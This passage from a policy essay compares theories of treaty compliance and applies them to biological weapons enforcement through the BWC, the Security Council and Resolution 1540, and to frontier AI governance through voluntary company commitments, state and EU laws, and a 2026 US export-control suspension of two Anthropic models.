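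They therefore looked at the "depth" of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Their example is two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if they both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by secretly keeping its own high while the other cuts. The only deterrent to cheating is that the cheated country will go back to high tariffs for a while.

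In one model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer threats, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to retaliate forever can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including a 5% interest rate, but in general a country must stand to lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain by cheating.

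Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, had argued the opposite, that most departures from treaties are not deliberate. The wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the staff or money to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions may have changed. They argue that sanctions do little about these causes, are expensive, and mostly fall on weak countries. They recommend helping countries comply, clearer procedures for settling disputes, and more transparency.

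Nobody can measure how often states comply with international rules. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia the whole time, and it is not obvious how to count that. Even perfect compliance may achieve little. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population collapsed because the quotas were too high.

The two views fit different kinds of rule. A poor country that has no law on dangerous pathogens probably needs lawyers and money, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But the Soviet Union did not lack lawyers or money when it violated the BWC by expanding its biological weapons programme. The most burdensome rules now under discussion, such as a limit on training frontier models, would tempt rich and capable states to cheat, so they look much more like the tariff example.

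### Later work and its limits

Later researchers have tried to separate a treaty's effect from the kind of government that joins it. In 2009 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties improved behaviour in some countries, mainly those partway between dictatorship and democracy, where citizens could use the treaty in court and in protests. In 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, which made governments look worse than they were. After he corrected for this, ratifying the UN's torture convention was associated with better human rights records, whereas earlier studies had associated it with worse ones.

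The tobacco treaty is a useful test of WHO's influence. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examined whether adopting the treaty in 2003 changed how much people smoke, not whether its recommended policies work. Global consumption was already falling, and it did not fall any faster afterwards. But consumption dropped below the projected level in rich and European countries and rose above it in poorer and Asian countries, so an unchanged global trend can hide large changes in both directions.

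Hoffman and colleagues' results are open to the same criticism. Their pooled average could hide a success like the Montreal Protocol, and 53 treaties is a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. "No measurable effect" can also mean too few good studies exist. The finding about enforcement is a correlation, so governments may add penalties only to treaties they already intend to keep.

Researchers who study particular agreements in depth also tend to find that these can succeed in more than one way. In *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, Kalfagianni and Young (2022) reviewed 147 articles and stressed credible leadership, attention to implementation and tools other than rules.

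The BWC would be very hard to test this way because nearly every country has joined, which leaves no comparison group. The evidence on biological weapons has to come from particular cases.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American defence department had paid for work at dozens of Ukrainian laboratories and clinics since 2005, under a programme to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The United States and Ukraine said the work was for public health, and the UN's disarmament office told the Security Council that it knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine.

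Russia first used Article V of the BWC, which led to a meeting in Geneva that September where the parties could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia became the first country to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, and it proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate.

On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained. It needed nine votes in favour and got two, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

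Supporters of the existing system can say that it worked, because the Council refused to lend its authority to a claim that few members believed. But the Council decided without sending anyone to inspect the laboratories, and a permanent member could use its veto to block an investigation into a well-founded accusation against it. The vote also gave people who believed the Russian claim no reason to change their minds. A standing team of inspectors could have visited the laboratories and published its findings, which would have helped Ukraine more than a failed resolution did.

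### Vetoes over Syria

The Security Council has acted on chemical weapons, where the evidence is much better. In September 2013, after the sarin attack near Damascus, it unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and threatened measures under the part of the UN Charter that allows sanctions and force. In 2015 it again voted unanimously, this time to create a joint team with the OPCW that could name those responsible for attacks.

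The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. Between February 2017 and April 2018, Russia vetoed six draft resolutions about chemical weapons in Syria. One would have imposed sanctions, and three would have extended the work of the team, which closed in November 2017.

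Governments that wanted an investigation then went to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted to let the organisation name perpetrators. This restored the fact-finding, but only the Security Council could impose penalties binding on every state. The earlier team had been effective enough that Syria's ally wanted to end it, so accurate findings do not guarantee action.

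The Council can also lose the ability to check its own sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was by then supplying Russia with ammunition.

### Resolution 1540

The Council has been more effective when its permanent members all feared the same thing. In 2004 they worried that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction, partly because investigators had just exposed a Pakistani scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously that April. It requires every state to do three things:

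- give no support to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- make it a crime for such groups to make, acquire or use them;
- control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export rules.

A Council committee collects reports, keeps a record of each country's laws and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. It cannot impose penalties itself.

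About 185 of the 193 UN member states have sent at least a first report under Security Council Resolution 1540, a much higher share than submit the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. Many have also passed new laws since the resolution was adopted in 2004. It is hard to tell how many of those laws resulted from it, because the attacks of September 2001 had already prompted governments to write counter-terrorism laws. The committee's reviews have also found persistent gaps, especially in the security of biological materials, and a government can report a law without having the inspectors to enforce it.

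This record fits the argument of Chayes and Chayes quite well. Few governments want terrorists to have biological weapons, so there is little temptation to cheat, and most of the remaining failures come from a lack of money and staff.

Resolution 1540 may also be the quickest route to global rules on made-to-order DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the resolution and the BWC already provide the legal basis, and that states would only need to clarify that both require screening. It says agreement is likely to be difficult at the moment. But the Security Council could clarify the resolution with nine votes and no veto, without needing the consent of the BWC's 189 parties.

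### Why biological weapons did not spread

Defenders of the BWC often credit it, or the taboo behind it, for how few countries have biological weapons. In the 1990s American officials suspected about a dozen countries of seeking them. In its recent reports, the State Department accuses two countries, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive programmes. No country admits to having one, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since Japan did in China during the Second World War.

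The best evidence for the taboo against biological weapons is how governments make and answer accusations of breaking it. The Soviet Union hid its programme and lied about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. In 2022, Russia based its case against the United States on an alleged breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Hiding a programme is expensive and leaves it vulnerable to defectors, so the rule burdens even governments that break it.

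But there are other explanations. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, three years before the BWC, his advisers thought that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary and that continuing it would only encourage poorer countries to copy it. The United States had therefore already given up the weapons that the treaty banned, so joining required little change.

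Iraq's behaviour also suggests that the taboo was not decisive. It used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, although the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use. By the 1991 Gulf War it had bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents, but it used none of them. It held back its chemical weapons too, which suggests that fear of American retaliation restrained it more than respect for the convention did.

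The norm against biological weapons probably helped by making programmes harder to pursue and by giving countries with no strong interest in the weapons a reason not to develop them. It did not stop governments that badly wanted them. South Africa, for example, ran a secret programme in the 1980s after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

New technology could tempt more governments to develop biological weapons. If an army could engineer a pathogen that was more predictable or that spared its own soldiers, complying with the BWC would require a real sacrifice for the first time.

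### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy, so at least 8 of the 20 had not. Most of the leading American developers had published one, but none of the Chinese signatories had.

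Some of the companies that published did not do everything they had promised. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing any safety information on it. Google replied that it had kept its promises. The commitments were worded loosely enough for both sides to make their case, and nobody was responsible for deciding between them.

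The Seoul commitments still had some effect, mainly on companies that published their policies after the summit. Before 2023 no leading developer had a published policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release. Most now do, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written theirs before the summit. Each company sets its own limits and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

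### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump now prefers for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

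1. Staff monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The White House accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments. Its outside auditor and board committee are both standard in company accounting, where they help stop managers from hiding bad news. But the accord has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. In accounting, investors can read the auditor's opinion and regulators can punish a false one.

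Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord's text allows that governments may eventually turn the steps into law. It is too early to tell whether the companies are complying, and this may remain unclear without published audits.

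### Laws with fines

Laws on frontier AI now cover some of the same ground as these promises.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and stay within self-set limits | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 American companies | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers that offer such models in the EU | For the most powerful models, assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
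| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

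Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect in 2027. It is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Independent auditors are optional under the White House accord.

A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million under the EU law, but only up to $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is less than an hour's revenue. By Downs and colleagues' standard, the New York fine might not deter a company that expected to get even a few days ahead of a rival by skipping a test.

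When a state requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, enforcement doesn't depend on fines alone. Staff who report a breach have legal protection, and a prosecutor can demand documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tried to use the California law against OpenAI, accusing it of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording of the framework was ambiguous. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can make the wording ambiguous.

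The EU's law is the strongest of these on paper, but the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out a way to comply. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. In the United States, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. National rules on AI are therefore easier to enforce than international ones, but not necessarily more stable.

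### How far one government can go

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a frontier model without any AI law. On 2 June, Trump had signed an order inviting companies to submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. This voluntary scheme replaced a compulsory one that he had revoked on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land (2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under its export control powers. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own staff, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without the government's permission. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5 was the same model for a small group of users, with some of those safeguards removed.

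Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by shutting off both models for all customers, although the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available. The directive was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Earlier controls had covered chips and the tools for making them.

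According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon had reported. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that the method had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find, and that applying the same standard would block almost every new model. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

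On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Anthropic promised in return to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI had received no such order but still limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

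The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order implicitly threatened every developer and made the review voluntary in name only. OpenAI's caution supports this. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading companies in August to settle how the review would work, but kept the resulting framework private, which annoyed smaller developers.

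The US government used the same power for a different purpose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatens its place in defence contracts. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one.

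Within four months, one government penalised the same company both for safeguards it considered too weak and for limits it considered too strict. No international body has this kind of enforcement power over a company, but how well the power protects the public depends on how officials choose to use it.

### What a UN norm would add

A UN rule on testing would not have made the US government act any faster in June. Anthropic objected to the process. It wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models under clear, public standards, and Congress could pass such a law without the UN.

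A common international standard would be more useful to the other countries. The June order applied to foreign users everywhere, including any foreign government's testers who were using the two models. Their governments had no way to see the evidence or ask for an exception. With an agreed definition of a dangerous flaw and a duty to share the evidence behind a suspension, a bank or regulator in another country would have known whether the model it had been using until that Friday put it at risk, though the standard would not have stopped the order.

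An international rule could also address the fear behind OpenAI's 2025 clause, that a careful company will lose to a careless one. Neither American nor Chinese law can reassure a developer that its rivals in the other country will be careful. But such a rule would require a deep commitment, which Downs and colleagues thought would fail without penalties, and the United States or China could veto any UN penalty. A norm alone would mostly influence companies that already wanted to be careful and needed a way to justify it to impatient investors.

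A taboo is also harder to build around frontier AI than around biological weapons, because governments boast about their AI industries but hide biological weapons programmes. A norm would have to target specific acts that no government wants to defend, such as releasing a model that its developer knows can help a beginner make a pathogen.

The clearest gain would be in countries that have no relevant law. Resolution 1540 gave governments a legal duty, a checklist and a place to ask for help, and many passed laws. A similar duty to screen DNA orders would reach the sellers that the voluntary consortium misses. The United States would be asking other countries to require screening that it does not yet require of its own companies, since the bill to make it compulsory has not become law.
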